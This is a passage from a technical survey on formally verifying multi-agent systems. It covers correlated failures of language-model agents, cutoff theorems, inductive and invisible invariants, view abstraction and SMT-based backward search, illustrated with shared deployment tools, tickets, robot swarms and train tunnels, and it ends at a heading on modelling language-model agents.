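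Even the correlations between every pair of agents do not determine how often all the agents fail together. For example, suppose three agents' failures depend on two fair coin tosses. Agent 1 fails if the first coin lands heads, agent 2 fails if the second does, and agent 3 fails if the coins match. Any two of these agents fail independently, but all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would if they were fully independent. If agent 3 instead fails when the coins differ, the three never fail together, although the pairwise correlations are still zero.

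*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures its effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1), so no vote among their answers could have been right on those problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.3 per cent.

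A team's reliability can be bounded without assuming independence. If a task passes through four agents that each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all four succeed is 66 per cent assuming independence, and between 60 and 90 per cent without that assumption. If each succeeds only 75 per cent of the time, the lower bound drops to zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise this bound by measuring how often groups of agents succeed together. On data from four-stage runs, using fourteen such measurements instead of ten raised it from about 25 to 41 per cent.

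Most of these studies count wrong answers, which are far more common than violations of a well-enforced safety rule, so their figures may not apply to rare violations. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) provides some evidence against correlated failures. Models had to return hazard codes for chemical substances, and on one set of runs independence predicted about three joint failures, but none occurred. The paper treats this as weak evidence because the failures were concentrated in a few of the seven substances and had a 4/7 probability of not coinciding by chance. Voting corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single agents. The remaining failure was not corrected because an external service returned an error to one agent, leaving only two answers, one of which omitted a code.

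## Cutoffs for multi-agent systems: agents, environment and knowledge

Most cutoff theorems come from research on concurrent programs, where invariants concern local states and the values in shared records. Multi-agent researchers also want to verify what an agent knows, for example whether an agent that opens a deployment tool can be certain that no other agent has it open. Starting in 2013, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London proved cutoffs for both kinds of property. Checking a system of two agents can then be enough to verify one of 3,000, if the agents use their environment roughly as a lock and not as a memory.

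### Agents and their environment

The starting point is the interpreted system, a standard model for reasoning about what agents know. In it, an agent template consists of:

- a finite set of local states, including a starting state;
- a set of actions;
- a protocol, which lists the actions the agent may take in each local state;
- a transition function, which gives the next local state.

The environment has a template of the same form, but each system contains exactly one copy of it, so it is a kind of leader. Its state is the shared state. A parameterised interpreted system consists of the environment template and one template for each role, with any number of agents in each role.

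Suppose the environment is a deployment tool that is either *idle* or *busy*. An agent is *waiting*, *using* the tool, or *done*. The action *open* takes the agent from *waiting* to *using* and the tool from *idle* to *busy*. The action *close* takes the agent to *done* and the tool back to *idle*. Each action changes the agent and the tool in one atomic step.

Kouvaros defines a synchronous and an interleaved version of the model. In the synchronous version, all agents act at once, and an agent's next state depends on its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that the agents took. The set records which actions occurred but not how many agents took each. Adding an agent that copies another agent's actions at the same moment therefore changes nothing for the others, so identical agents cannot guarantee "at most one agent acts". Kouvaros has a method for this version that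 is sound (its answers are always right) and complete (it always gives an answer).

In the interleaved version, one action happens at a time, and the type of action determines who takes part:

| Type of action | Who takes part | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asynchronous | One agent | An agent edits its private notes |
| Agent–environment | One agent and the environment | An agent opens the tool |
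| Multi-role | One agent from each of two roles, and the environment | A coder hands a change to a reviewer |
| Role-synchronous | All agents in one role, and the environment | All coders switch to a new version |
| Global-synchronous | All agents and the environment | Everyone stops for maintenance |

### What an agent knows

The safety invariant for the deployment tool is that two agents never use it at once:

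> For all agents i ≠ j: AG ¬(using(i) ∧ using(j))

AG means "in every run, at every moment". A second formula expresses that an agent using the tool knows that nobody else is using it:

> For all agents i ≠ j: AG (using(i) → K_i ¬using(j))

K_i φ means "agent i knows φ". It holds if φ is true in every reachable state of the whole system in which agent i has the same local state as now. An agent can know φ in this sense even if it would never draw that conclusion.

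With two agents, the system has eight reachable states. Agent 1 is *using* in two of them, and agent 2 is *waiting* or *done* in those states. So when agent 1 is using the tool, it knows that agent 2 is not.

Here the knowledge formula adds nothing to the invariant. Whether agent i is using the tool depends only on its own local state, so both formulas say that no reachable state has two users. Knowledge is a separate matter when the fact in question concerns somebody else:

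> For all agents i ≠ j: AG (done(i) → K_j done(i))

This means that whenever agent i has finished, agent j knows it. It fails with two agents because agent 2's local state is *waiting* both at the start and after agent 1 has finished, so agent 2 cannot distinguish the two. If agent 2 had to act on agent 1's result, it would need another local state to record that agent 1 had finished.

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) verifies properties of this kind for robots that move forward in step, each on its own track. Each robot has a sensor that can be wrong by one position, and it halts when the sensor reads 3 or more. The goal is to stop at position 2, 3 or 4. A robot that has halted knows that every other robot is also at one of these positions. But it does not know that the others have halted, since their sensors may have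 given lower readings.

For 3,000 agents, a formula about every ordered pair stands for 8,997,000 separate formulas. By symmetry, the checker only needs to check the one about agents 1 and 2. The logic can express claims about all runs, but not claims that some run exists. It also excludes the "next step" operator, as the token-ring theorem does.

### Three classes with small cutoffs

In a 2016 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio identify three notable classes of such systems. In the table, m is the number of agents of a given role that appear in the property. Every class also allows asynchronous actions, and the cutoff for each role is at least 1.

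| Other actions in the class | Condition on the environment | Cutoff for each role | Systems to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-synchronous and global-synchronous | None | m | 1 |
| Agent–environment and global-synchronous | Simulation | m | 1 |
| Agent–environment, and multi-role where one partner keeps its local state | Simulation | m + d | All combinations from m up to the cutoff |

The number d counts the local states in which an agent may have to be present so that a partner can act.

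The class without agent–environment actions has the easiest proof. The 2013 paper gives it for a single template. Take a property about agents 1 and 2 in a system of 3,000:

- **Removing agents.** Delete the other 2,998. Any step that one of them took alone affected nobody else. Any step that everyone took can still happen, because agents 1 and 2 take part in it.
- **Adding agents.** Let each new agent copy agent 1. It repeats agent 1's asynchronous steps immediately afterwards, so it is ready whenever everyone has to act together.

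Two agents are therefore enough, and the method always gives an answer. But no agent in this class can act with the environment by itself, so none can claim a lock. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's follow-up, *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, calls this a severe limitation and adds agent–environment actions.

### The simulation condition

With agent–environment actions, deleting an agent is no longer harmless, because the agent may have changed the environment in a way that the others relied on. The follow-up paper rules this out with a condition on the templates, and the thesis extends that condition to several roles. A preliminary requirement is that the environment permit each shared action in exactly one of its states. If a tool accepts *open* in three states, the model must treat *open* as three different actions.

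The condition then pairs local states of the agent with states of the environment. The two starting states form a pair. Now suppose local state q and environment state e form a pair, and the agent could get from q, by asynchronous steps alone, to a shared action a. Then:

- the environment must permit a in state e;
- the two states that result from a must also form a pair.

If such a pairing exists, the environment simulates the agent. For the deployment tool, the first pair is (*waiting*, *idle*). The agent's only possible shared action is *open*. The tool permits it when *idle*, and the pair becomes (*using*, *busy*). The only shared action is then *close*, which the tool permits when *busy*, and the pair becomes (*done*, *idle*). An agent that is *done* has no further actions, so the condition holds.

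The consequence is that a new user always finds the tool in its starting state. To see why, follow a run in which only single agents act with the tool:

1. An agent that has not used the tool yet belongs with the starting state. Its first shared action is possible only there.
2. An agent that returns to the tool can act only in the state in which it last left the tool, because that state forms a pair with its local state.
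3. Now go through the changeovers from one agent to another in order. An agent that is new to the tool finds it in the starting state, by step 1. A returning agent left at an earlier changeover, when the tool was in its starting state, so by step 2 it finds the tool there again.

This gives the cutoff. Suppose a system of 3,000 agents has a witness in which agents 1 and 2 use the tool at once. We can delete every step by the other agents. Whenever a deleted stretch of steps used the tool and agent 1 or 2 used it afterwards, the tool was in its starting state both before and after that stretch. Agents 1 and 2 therefore find the tool in the same state as in the large system, so the two-agent system would have the same violation. But none of the two-agent system's eight reachable states has both agents using the tool, so the invariant holds for 3,000 agents and for any other number.

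In the other direction, added agents can stay idle unless there are global-synchronous actions, which require every agent to take part. Before such an action, each added agent copies agent 1's steps until it can take part too. The follow-up paper therefore sets the cutoff at m or 2, whichever is larger, while the thesis allows 1. The difference can affect how a violation should be interpreted. Suppose an agent may take a global-synchronous action only while it is using the tool. A lone agent can open the tool and then take the action, but two agents never can, because both would have to be using the tool at once. A violation that depends on this action therefore occurs with one agent but not with two. If there is no violation with one agent, however, there is none in any larger system.

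### A tool that fails the condition

The tool now has a log with room for three entries. Each session adds an entry, and once the log is full, the tool deploys changes without recording them. Each agent deploys once. The invariant is that no agent makes an unrecorded deployment.

The invariant mentions one agent, so anyone who applied the cutoff without checking the condition would test a single agent and find no fault. Three agents fill the log, so when there are four, the last deployment goes unrecorded.

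This system fails the condition in its starting state. The tool accepts *open* with zero, one, two or three entries in its log, and these count as four different actions. A *waiting* agent's template allows any of them, but at the start the tool permits only the one for an empty log. If the tool instead moved each entry to an archive that no agent reads, it would return to its starting state after every session and the condition would hold.

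A developer can use Kouvaros's test instead of constructing the pairing by hand. The test builds the system with only one agent and checks that the environment's protocol permits a shared action whenever the agent's protocol does. It runs in polynomial time.

Safe designs can also fail the test. One example is the ticket with an atomic claim, where an agent that reads "taken" moves to *stopped*. The template allows an agent in *ready* to read "taken", but the agent cannot do so while the record holds "free", so the condition fails. If this step is removed, an agent that misses the ticket stays in *ready* forever, the condition holds, and a check with two agents proves that at most one agent pays. The two designs are equally safe and differ only in whether agents that miss the ticket find out.

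This explains why the condition is useful and what its main restriction is. If each new user finds the environment in its starting state, no agent can leave anything in it for the next one. Only a global-synchronous action, in which every agent takes part, can make a lasting change that others then use. The condition suits a lock or a tool that resets itself, but agents usually share memory so that one can read what another wrote. Kouvaros acknowledges this difficulty for cache-coherence protocols, which also involve shared memory.

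Without the condition, there may be no single cutoff for all properties about two agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a small example, which can be described as agents sharing a slot. An agent may fill the slot when it is empty, after which it stops for good, or empty the slot when it is full, after which it can start again. One property of this system to check is "if agent 1 empties the slot k times, agent 2 never empties it". A violation needs at least k + 1 emptyings, and so k + 1 agents that have each filled the slot once and stopped. The agent that empties it last cannot be one of them, so the smallest violation has k + 2 agents. The property has a cutoff for each k, but the cutoff grows with k, even though the agent template has only three local states.

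### Agents that need a partner

Multi-role actions need slightly larger cutoffs. In Kouvaros's example, robots leave a nest to look for food, and each food source is an agent with the local states *not found* and *found*. A robot can spot a source only if the source is in the state *not found*. Spotting changes the robot's local state but not the source's, so the action resembles a disjunctive guard.

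If the proof deletes a food source, a robot may lose the partner it needs. The flooding argument again solves this by keeping one additional agent for each local state that a partner may have to be in. Robots have one such state, moving towards food, and food sources have two. A property about one robot and one source therefore has a cutoff of 1 + 1 = 2 robots and 1 + 2 = 3 sources. The checker has to try all six combinations, from one of each up to two robots and three sources.

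The environment also limits flooding. An additional agent can move to its place only if the environment returns to its starting state afterwards, because otherwise the agents in the property could not use it. If no such path exists, the additional agent stays in its initial state. The proof then uses the simulation condition to show that the larger system could not have relied on an agent in that place either.

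### When the condition fails

The procedures for the two classes that rely on the simulation condition are sound but incomplete. They give no answer when the condition fails, and the property may still hold or fail at every size. Kouvaros has a more general procedure for this case:

1. Build an abstract system that includes everything the systems of all sizes can do.
2. If the abstract system has the property, so does every real system, and the procedure stops.
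3. Otherwise, look for a size at which a real system can imitate the abstract one. That size is a cutoff, and a check there settles the question.

This procedure is also sound but incomplete, because the search in the third step may never end. It also takes more computation, since the abstract system can grow exponentially with the size of the templates. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) uses logic solvers to look for unwanted states in systems of this kind.

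Kouvaros applied the general procedure to the alpha algorithm, which is designed to keep a swarm of robots together using only short-range wireless. A robot is connected if enough others are in range. If it loses its connection, it turns around. When it is connected again, it makes a random quarter turn and carries on. The property to check is that every robot knows it will be connected infinitely often.

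Earlier work had found that the algorithm violates the property for three robots on a small grid. Larger swarms can behave differently, so this result did not show whether they would also fail. The abstract system violated the property, and Kouvaros then showed that three robots can imitate the abstract system, which makes 3 a cutoff. Adding robots therefore does not fix the algorithm in this setting. In the failing run, two robots head east and stay connected to each other. The third heads west, turns around, and follows them without ever being connected to either.

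### How large the checks were

Kouvaros and Lomuscio built these methods into a model checker called MCMAS-P. The times below include the search for the cutoff.

| System | Agents in the property | Cutoff | Reachable states at the cutoff | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots with faulty sensors | 2 | 2 | 201 | Under 0.1 s |
| Trains that share a tunnel | 2 | 2 | 8 | Under 0.1 s |
| The same, with priority and normal trains | 2 of each | 2 of each | 64 | 0 s, rounded |
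| Robots that look for food | 1 robot, 1 source | 2 robots, 3 sources | 648 | 0 s, rounded |
| Alpha algorithm | 1 | 3 | 177,243 | 532 s |

The trains behave like agents with the deployment tool, except that the trains come round again. The tunnel holds one train at a time, and a traffic light is the environment. For the alpha algorithm, 507 of the 532 seconds went to finding the cutoff, a search that the simulation condition makes unnecessary.

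Kouvaros also checked three cache-coherence protocols with the general procedure. In each case the abstract system already had the property, so no cutoff was needed, and the checks took one to six seconds. So a system that does not meet the simulation condition can still be easy to verify.

For comparison, the researchers ran the ordinary model checker on larger systems. It took 18 seconds for 30 robots and 868 seconds for 60, but did not finish within an hour for 90. For trains, it took 3 seconds for 20, 128 seconds for 40 and 1,317 seconds for 60, but ran out of time for 80. The system with 60 robots has about 3.6 × 10^57 reachable states, far more than the 10^15 that Kouvaros gives as a typical figure for such tools. The checker could still handle it because very regular sets of states compress well. Direct checks can therefore sometimes handle dozens of agents.

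None of these experiments used agents built on language models. The researchers wrote the templates themselves, for trains, robots and caches with known rules. The experiments show that checking is fast once there is a small template that fits the conditions, but they don't show how hard it would be to write one for a language-model agent.

### Agents that join, leave or fail

The theorems above assume that the number of agents stays the same during a run. In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues drop this assumption and let agents join and leave while the system runs, so the total number of agents that take part can be infinite.

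When agents can join and leave during a run, a safety invariant can often still be checked on systems with a fixed number of agents. To do this, we add the local states *absent* and *left* to the template and start every agent in *absent*. A witness to a violation is finite, so only finitely many agents join before the violation, and some fixed n is large enough to include them all. Absent agents must be able to take part in global-synchronous actions without any effect. The method does not work for properties of infinite runs, such as the alpha algorithm's endless reconnection, because infinitely many agents may join in a single run.

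Another assumption is that every agent follows its template. A 2017 extension allows faulty agents, and its case study determines the threshold below which the alpha algorithm is robust to faults. If any number of agents may be faulty, a developer can add the faulty steps to the template. A threshold makes the proof harder because it ties the number of faulty agents to the total number of agents. If at most one agent in ten may be faulty, a system of 3,000 can have up to 300 faulty agents, but a system of two cannot have any. Deleting healthy agents from a witness raises the proportion of faulty ones, so a proof that keeps only the two agents in the violation may end up with a system that exceeds the threshold.

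### Unlimited data, strategies and neural networks

Templates have finitely many local states, which forces some artificial limits, such as the robots' track having only eight positions in the 2013 model. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017), in *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction*, allow an unlimited number of agents and variables with unlimited ranges. Predicate abstraction replaces a variable with the answers to finitely many yes-or-no questions. For a robot on an endless track, the questions could be "is it before the goal region?" and "is it past the goal region?". The finite template has to allow every step that any real position allows. If coarse questions lead to a false alarm, the verifier has to use finer ones.

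Other work verifies a different kind of property, written in alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can achieve whatever the others do, for example that two reviewers can always block a deployment. *Parameterised model checking for alternating-time temporal logic* (2016) reports that verifying such properties for any number of agents is undecidable in general. It gives a sound and complete method, based on counter abstraction, for a special class of systems and demonstrates it on the trains with priorities.

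Neural-symbolic agents interpret their observations with a neural network and choose actions by explicit rules. The cutoff theorems assume that an agent's protocol is a finite table. If the network has fixed weights, gives the same output for the same input, and receives only finitely many different inputs, a developer can run it on all of them and write the results into the table. The theorems then apply unchanged. A camera image or a real-valued sensor reading has far too many possible values for that, so the verifier must instead divide the inputs into finitely many regions and prove which outputs the network can give in each one. This work does not grow with the number of agents that use the same network, but it can be much harder than the check at the cutoff.

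## Proofs that cover every size without a known cutoff

Some families have no cutoff theorem that applies to them, and others have a cutoff too large to check, like the 4,096 agents that overflow the twelve flags when each agent holds a lock. A developer can still try to prove such a family safe by reasoning about single steps instead of whole runs.

The proof uses an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. Pnueli, Ruah and Zuck, in *Automatic Deductive Verification with Invisible Invariants*, start from the standard rule for such proofs. To prove a safety invariant p, find a condition φ such that:

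1. φ is true in every initial state;
2. if φ is true and any agent takes a step, φ is still true afterwards;
3. whenever φ is true, p is true.

By the first two facts, φ is true in every reachable state, however long the run. By the third, so is p.

### Strengthening "at most one agent acts"

For the ticket with an atomic claim, the invariant p, "at most one agent is in *acting*", holds for any number of agents.

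But p is not inductive. Suppose agent 1 is in *acting*, agent 2 is in *ready*, and the record holds "free". Only one agent is in *acting*, so p is true. Agent 2 can now claim the ticket, which puts two agents in *acting*. No run reaches the state before agent 2's claim, because agent 1 would have written "taken" when it claimed the ticket. The induction step must still cover that state because it applies to every state in which φ is true, reachable or not.

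The remedy is to strengthen p until it excludes such states:

> At most one agent is in *acting*, and if any agent is in *acting*, the record holds "taken".

This φ is true at the start, when no agent is in *acting*. A claim can happen only when the record holds "free". By φ, no agent is in *acting* then, so after the claim exactly one agent is, and the record holds "taken". The only other step takes an agent from *ready* to *stopped* and changes nothing that φ depends on. So φ is inductive, and it implies p.

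The compositional proof of the same fact needed an extra variable, *last*, because each of its assertions concerned only one agent. Here φ can compare two agents directly.

People used to find φ by hand. Pnueli and colleagues describe a cycle in which a person tries to prove a candidate for all n, usually with an interactive theorem prover, then corrects the candidate and starts a new proof if the first one fails. Their method automates both the search for φ and the proof.

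### Invisible invariants

The search begins with a small instance. For the atomic ticket with three agents, it goes as follows:

1. Compute all reachable states. While the record holds "free", all three agents are in *ready*. Once it holds "taken", exactly one agent is in *acting*, and each of the others is in *ready* or *stopped*.
2. Look at only two of the three agents, and list what they can be doing. With "free", both are in *ready*. With "taken", every combination occurs except both in *acting*, because the third agent may be the one that acts.
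3. Require every pair of agents, in a system of any size, to match this list.

The resulting φ is "For any two agents, if the record holds 'free', both are in *ready*, and if it holds 'taken', they are not both in *acting*." It includes the strengthening we found by hand. Pnueli and colleagues call such invariants invisible because the program can use them without showing them to the user.

φ is still only a guess, and it can be wrong if it came from too small an instance. With two agents, one is always in *acting* once the record holds "taken", so the list would require one of any two agents to be in *acting* whenever the record holds "taken". With three agents, that condition fails after the first claim, because the other two agents are both still in *ready*.

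The program therefore has to check the rule's three conditions for every n. Pnueli and colleagues prove that checking a few small sizes is enough. Suppose the induction step fails with 3,000 agents, so that φ is true before one agent moves but some pair of agents violates it afterwards. If we delete every agent except that pair and the one that moved, φ is still true before the step, because it was true of all pairs. The agent can still make its move, because in their class of systems a step can depend only on the presence of the agent that moves and any agents that a shared variable names. The induction step therefore also fails with three agents.

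If the shared state includes b variables that hold an agent's name, the proof must also keep the agents those variables name before and after the step, which adds at most 2b agents. Checking systems of up to 2b + 3 agents is then enough for conditions about pairs, and up to 2b + 2 is enough for conditions about one agent at a time. Such a result is called a small-model theorem. The ticket has no such variables, so three agents are enough.

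This argument depends on full symmetry, because the proof gives the remaining agents new numbers after deleting the others.

Pnueli and colleagues applied the method to a cache protocol by Steve German, in which clients ask a home process for shared or exclusive access to a piece of memory. The invariant is that if one client has exclusive access, no other client has any access. The protocol mixes disjunctive and conjunctive guards, so Emerson and Kahlon's theorem does not cover it. The program proved the invariant for any number of clients using only the instance with four clients.

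The method can fail on a safe system because the guess may not be inductive. *Commutativity Simplifies Proofs of Parameterized Programs* (2023) notes that failure does not show whether a suitable condition about k agents exists. The paper instead builds on thread-modular proofs, a method that either finds such a condition or proves that none exists, as long as the underlying solver succeeds. Fang, Piterman and colleagues note in *Liveness with Invisible Ranking* that the small-model theorem also does not cover liveness properties.

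Newer tools also learn from small instances. *Formal Verification of Parameterized Systems based on Induction* (2025) reports that inductive invariants often change little as a protocol grows, and that I4 was the first tool to exploit this automatically for distributed protocols. These tools have handled cache-coherence and distributed protocols, but they struggle to handle both well. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) presents a method that computes a new instance size to learn from when a proof candidate fails.

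### A small model is not a cutoff

The "three" that settles the ticket's induction step is a small-model bound, not a cutoff for the ticket. The bound applies to one step of one proof, and it means that if a step can turn φ from true to false at any size, some step can do so at a small size. A cutoff would have to cover whole runs, so that whenever a run violates the invariant at some size, there is also a violating run at a size up to the cutoff.

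The numbers can be far apart. The memory with eight slots has a cutoff of 8, because it takes eight entries to push out the safety notice. Its shared state holds no agent's name, so Pnueli and colleagues' bound for conditions about one agent is 2. Let φ be "the notice is in the memory", and compare two checks with two agents:

| Check with two agents | States it starts from | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
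| Model checking | The initial state | No violation, because two agents add only two entries |
| Induction step | Every state in which φ is true | Failure |

The induction step fails in a state where the memory holds seven entries besides the notice and one agent has yet to write. Eight agents can reach that state, though two cannot. Strengthening φ cannot fix the proof, because the invariant is false for eight agents.

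So the induction check with two agents exposes a fault that an exhaustive search of two-agent runs cannot. If the check and the other two conditions had all succeeded, they would have proved the invariant for every n. But unlike a violation found by model checking, a failed induction check does not always mean the protocol is unsafe. The check also fails for the atomic ticket, which is safe, if φ is just "at most one agent is in *acting*".

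### Views of a few agents at a time

Abdulla, Haziza and Holík, in *All for the Price of Few*, also generalise from a few agents, but they do not have to choose the number in advance. A view is what is left of a state after dropping all but at most k agents. Their algorithm starts with k = 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Search the systems of up to k agents. If a run violates the invariant, report it and stop.
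2. Collect the views of the initial states. Build every state, of any size, whose views are all in the collection. Let each of these states take every possible step, and add the views of the results. Continue until no new view appears.
3. If no state that fits the collection violates the invariant, the invariant holds at every size. Otherwise, increase k by one and start again.

Emerson and Kahlon's mutual-exclusion example has the local states *outside*, *waiting* and *editing*. For k = 1, the collection contains all three. A state with two editing agents is consistent with that collection, so the algorithm cannot yet rule out a violation. For k = 2, the collection contains every pair except two editing agents, because a waiting agent can start editing only when nobody else is editing. The algorithm therefore reports that the system is safe for any number of agents.

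Infinitely many states fit a collection because states can have any size, but Abdulla and colleagues prove that in this model the second step needs only states with at most k + 1 agents. An agent's move changes a view only if the view includes that agent. If the agent's guard is disjunctive, the move may depend on one agent outside the view, so the proof keeps that outside agent too. A conjunctive guard stays true when other agents are removed, so it requires no extra agent. Other forms of communication may need slightly larger states.

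The method does not require full symmetry. Abdulla and colleagues demonstrate it on Burns' mutual exclusion protocol, where the processes are arranged in a row and each checks the flags of those to its left or right. A view of a row keeps the order of its processes. The method also works for rings and trees, as long as the rules refer to relative positions rather than particular agents.

The method can also handle checks that are not atomic. A proof often assumes that an agent can test "no other agent is editing" in one step, but a real program usually checks the others one by one, and they can change state in the meantime. Abdulla and colleagues point out that modelling this loop as a single step leaves out runs of the real program. A safety proof that assumes an atomic check therefore does not apply to an agent that reads a registry one entry at a time. Abdulla and colleagues adapt the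 method to track agents that are partway through the loop.

The algorithm runs automatically once the developer has written the model. If the system is unsafe, the first step eventually finds a violation. If it is safe, the algorithm may keep raising k forever, since the general problem is undecidable. The algorithm is guaranteed to terminate for many systems whose states form a well-quasi-order, meaning that any infinite sequence of states contains one that is included in a later one. These include Petri nets, a standard model in which steps consume and produce tokens. The program finished on every benchmark the researchers tried, and typically needed instances with only three or four processes.

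### Detecting a cutoff during the search

Another approach is to check one agent, then two, then three, and look for the point at which larger systems stop producing anything new. Kaiser, Kroening and Wahl (2010), in *Dynamic Cutoff Detection in Parameterized Concurrent Programs*, do this for identical finite-state threads that communicate through shared variables. They look for reachable thread states, each consisting of the values of the shared variables and the local state of one thread.

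In a monotone family, additional agents can only add thread states. There are finitely many thread states, so beyond some number of agents, no new ones appear. But a pause in growth doesn't prove that this number has been reached. In the example with ten levels of approval, no new local state appears between 512 and 1,022 agents, but with 1,023, an agent can issue an approval at level 10.

A more careful test is based on how a new thread state could arise. Suppose the checker has found every thread state that n agents can reach, and a run of a larger system then reaches its first new one. The new thread state can't belong to the agent that just moved, because that agent was in a known thread state and could have made the same move in the system with n agents. It must belong to an agent that did not move while another agent changed the shared variables.

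The checker can list every combination of a known thread state and a change that another agent could make to the shared variables at that point. If every resulting thread state is already known, n is a cutoff for thread states. If some are new, a separate search has to determine whether some number of agents can reach them.

For the atomic ticket, one agent reaches ("free", *ready*) and ("taken", *acting*). A second agent adds ("taken", *ready*) and ("taken", *stopped*). Only a claim changes the record, and all other agents are in *ready* when it happens. The claim moves them to ("taken", *ready*), which two agents already reach, so two agents are a cutoff. A thread state describes only one agent, so to check "at most one agent acts" the developer adds a shared variable that counts claims up to two. The cutoff is still 2, and the variable never reaches 2.

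This method is also automatic, and for finite-state threads it can always reach an answer, though the final search may take too much time or memory. It requires all threads to be identical. Liu and Wahl (2018) extend the idea from the number of threads to other resources, such as the number of context switches, where one thread interrupts another. Reachability is undecidable for threads with recursive procedures, and limiting context switches had been a way to find bugs. Liu and Wahl study how the program's behaviour changes as the limit rises, and can sometimes use the same technique to prove that there are no bugs.

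### Searching backwards from the violation

A search can also begin with the violation. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2021), in *SMT-based Safety Checking of Parameterized Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the bad states with a formula of the form "there are agents such that …". They then compute a formula for all states from which one step leads to a bad state, then for the states one step before those, and so on. The search ends in one of two ways:

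- If the formula includes an initial state, the system is unsafe.
- If a further step back adds no new states, the system is safe.

These formulas don't mention the total number of agents, so each describes states of every size, and the method doesn't need a cutoff. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, runs both tests.

For the atomic ticket, the search starts with "two agents are in *acting*". One step earlier, one agent is in *acting*, another is in *ready*, and the record holds "free". This is the kind of state that made the induction step fail. No state can precede it, because no step writes "free" and every claim writes "taken". The search therefore ends without reaching an initial state. Excluding both kinds of state gives an inductive invariant, so the backward search has found a strengthening automatically.

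Felli and colleagues also give agents a read-only data store, such as a table of permissions that stays fixed during a run. The developer need not know what the table contains, because the search covers every possible content. In their example, robots try to get from room A through room B to room C, and any door may be open or closed:

- A robot in A can switch off the alarm that guards the way from B to C.
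- Whenever a robot moves from A to B, the alarm comes back on.
- Entering C arms a pulse that disables at least one robot there, but perhaps not all of them.

The program checks whether a robot can still be working in C after the pulse. This takes at least three robots. Two go to B, the third switches off the alarm from A, and the first two enter C, where one may survive the pulse. The program found this run of nine actions in 56 seconds with one solver and 142 seconds with another, without being given the number of robots.

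If the system is unsafe, the search always ends, but if it is safe, the search may run forever. Whenever the search ends, its answer is correct. Felli and colleagues prove that it always ends, even for safe systems, if the bad states and the transitions satisfy a condition called locality. Roughly, this means the formulas may compare an agent's data with constants but not with another agent's data. For example, "one agent has order 17 and another has order 18" is allowed, but "two agents have the same order" is not. A developer can often check for locality by reading the guards and the description of the bad states.

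In Felli and colleagues' method, each role can have its own template, and agents with the same template are interchangeable. Kouvaros's procedure for comparable systems may give no answer if it finds no cutoff. However, Felli and colleagues' method handles only safety, not what agents know, and it gives weaker guarantees when all agents must act at once. They leave for future work the case where agents can write to a data store as well as read it.

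### Proving the cutoff for one system

Some safe systems have no inductive invariant that refers to only a fixed number of agents. Suppose agents share a count of open reservations that starts at zero. Each agent adds one when it makes a reservation and subtracts one when it cancels. The invariant that the count never falls below zero holds because the count always equals the number of agents with a reservation.

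A condition about two agents at a time can require the count to be at least 2 whenever two agents have reservations. But it still allows three agents to have reservations while the count is 2. If one of them cancels, two reservations remain and the count is 1, which violates the condition. Requiring a count of at least 3 for three agents leaves the same problem with four. Lotan and colleagues cite a proof that no condition about a fixed number of agents works for this program, which they call PlusMinus.

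They prove a cutoff for the particular system instead, using a relation between larger and smaller states. For a cutoff of k, the relation must meet four conditions:

- The smaller state has fewer agents.
- Every initial state with more than k agents has a smaller initial state as its partner.
- When the larger system takes a step, the smaller one can follow with steps of its own or stay as it is, and the resulting states are again partners.
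- If the larger state violates the invariant, so does the smaller one.

A violation with 3,000 agents then implies one with fewer, and repeating the argument leads to a violation with at most k.

For the reservations, the smaller state leaves out one agent and, if that agent has a reservation, subtracts one from the count. The deleted agent's steps change nothing in the smaller system, and all other steps happen in both systems. The smaller count never exceeds the larger one, so a negative count stays negative. Repeating the deletion leaves a single agent, so the cutoff is 1.

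Lotan and colleagues wrote such relations for eight systems. The solver Z3 checked each set of conditions in under ten seconds.

| System | Cutoff |
| --- | --- |
| Nodes in a tree report that they have finished | 2 nodes |
| Values echoed in successive rounds | 3 rounds, 2 values |
| A simple consensus protocol | 2 values, 2 quorums, 4 nodes |
| A lock server | 2 nodes |
| A token that travels along a linked list | 3 nodes |
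| PlusMinus | 1 thread |
| Threads add up the same array | 2 threads, 2 array positions |
| The same, but each thread uses its own order | 2 threads, 4 array positions |

If a system can grow in several ways, the method bounds them one at a time, and the order may matter. In the consensus protocol, a quorum is a group of nodes that must agree, and any two quorums share at least one node. Once the proof has reduced the quorums to two, it needs to keep only the nodes they share and can delete the rest.

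For the tree, this approach has the further advantage of covering only finite trees, which are the ones that matter. The formulas that describe the tree cannot exclude infinite trees, where a root may have descendants but no immediate children. Such a root could finish at once while all the other nodes are still working, and this impossible case makes inductive proofs in this logic fail. Deleting one node at a time avoids the problem because it works only for finite trees. It also does not require symmetry, since the developer's relation can treat the root differently.

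Z3 checks the proof automatically, but the developer has to supply the bound, choose which agents the proof may delete, and describe how the rest of the state changes. Some proofs also need an invariant or hints for the solver. If a condition fails, Z3 returns a counterexample that can help the developer repair the relation. The system may still have a cutoff at that bound or at a different one.

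Deletion is hardest when other agents have reacted to what the deleted agent did. In the atomic ticket, deleting the agent that claimed the record leaves the record "free", so any agent that stopped because it read "taken" has to go back to *ready* in the smaller state. Verifying this relation also requires the fact that the record holds "taken" whenever an agent is in *acting*, which is already enough to prove the ticket safe by ordinary induction. Lotan and colleagues report the same for their lock server, where the cutoff proof needed an invariant that was enough to prove safety on its own.

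## Modelling a language-model agent so that a theorem applies

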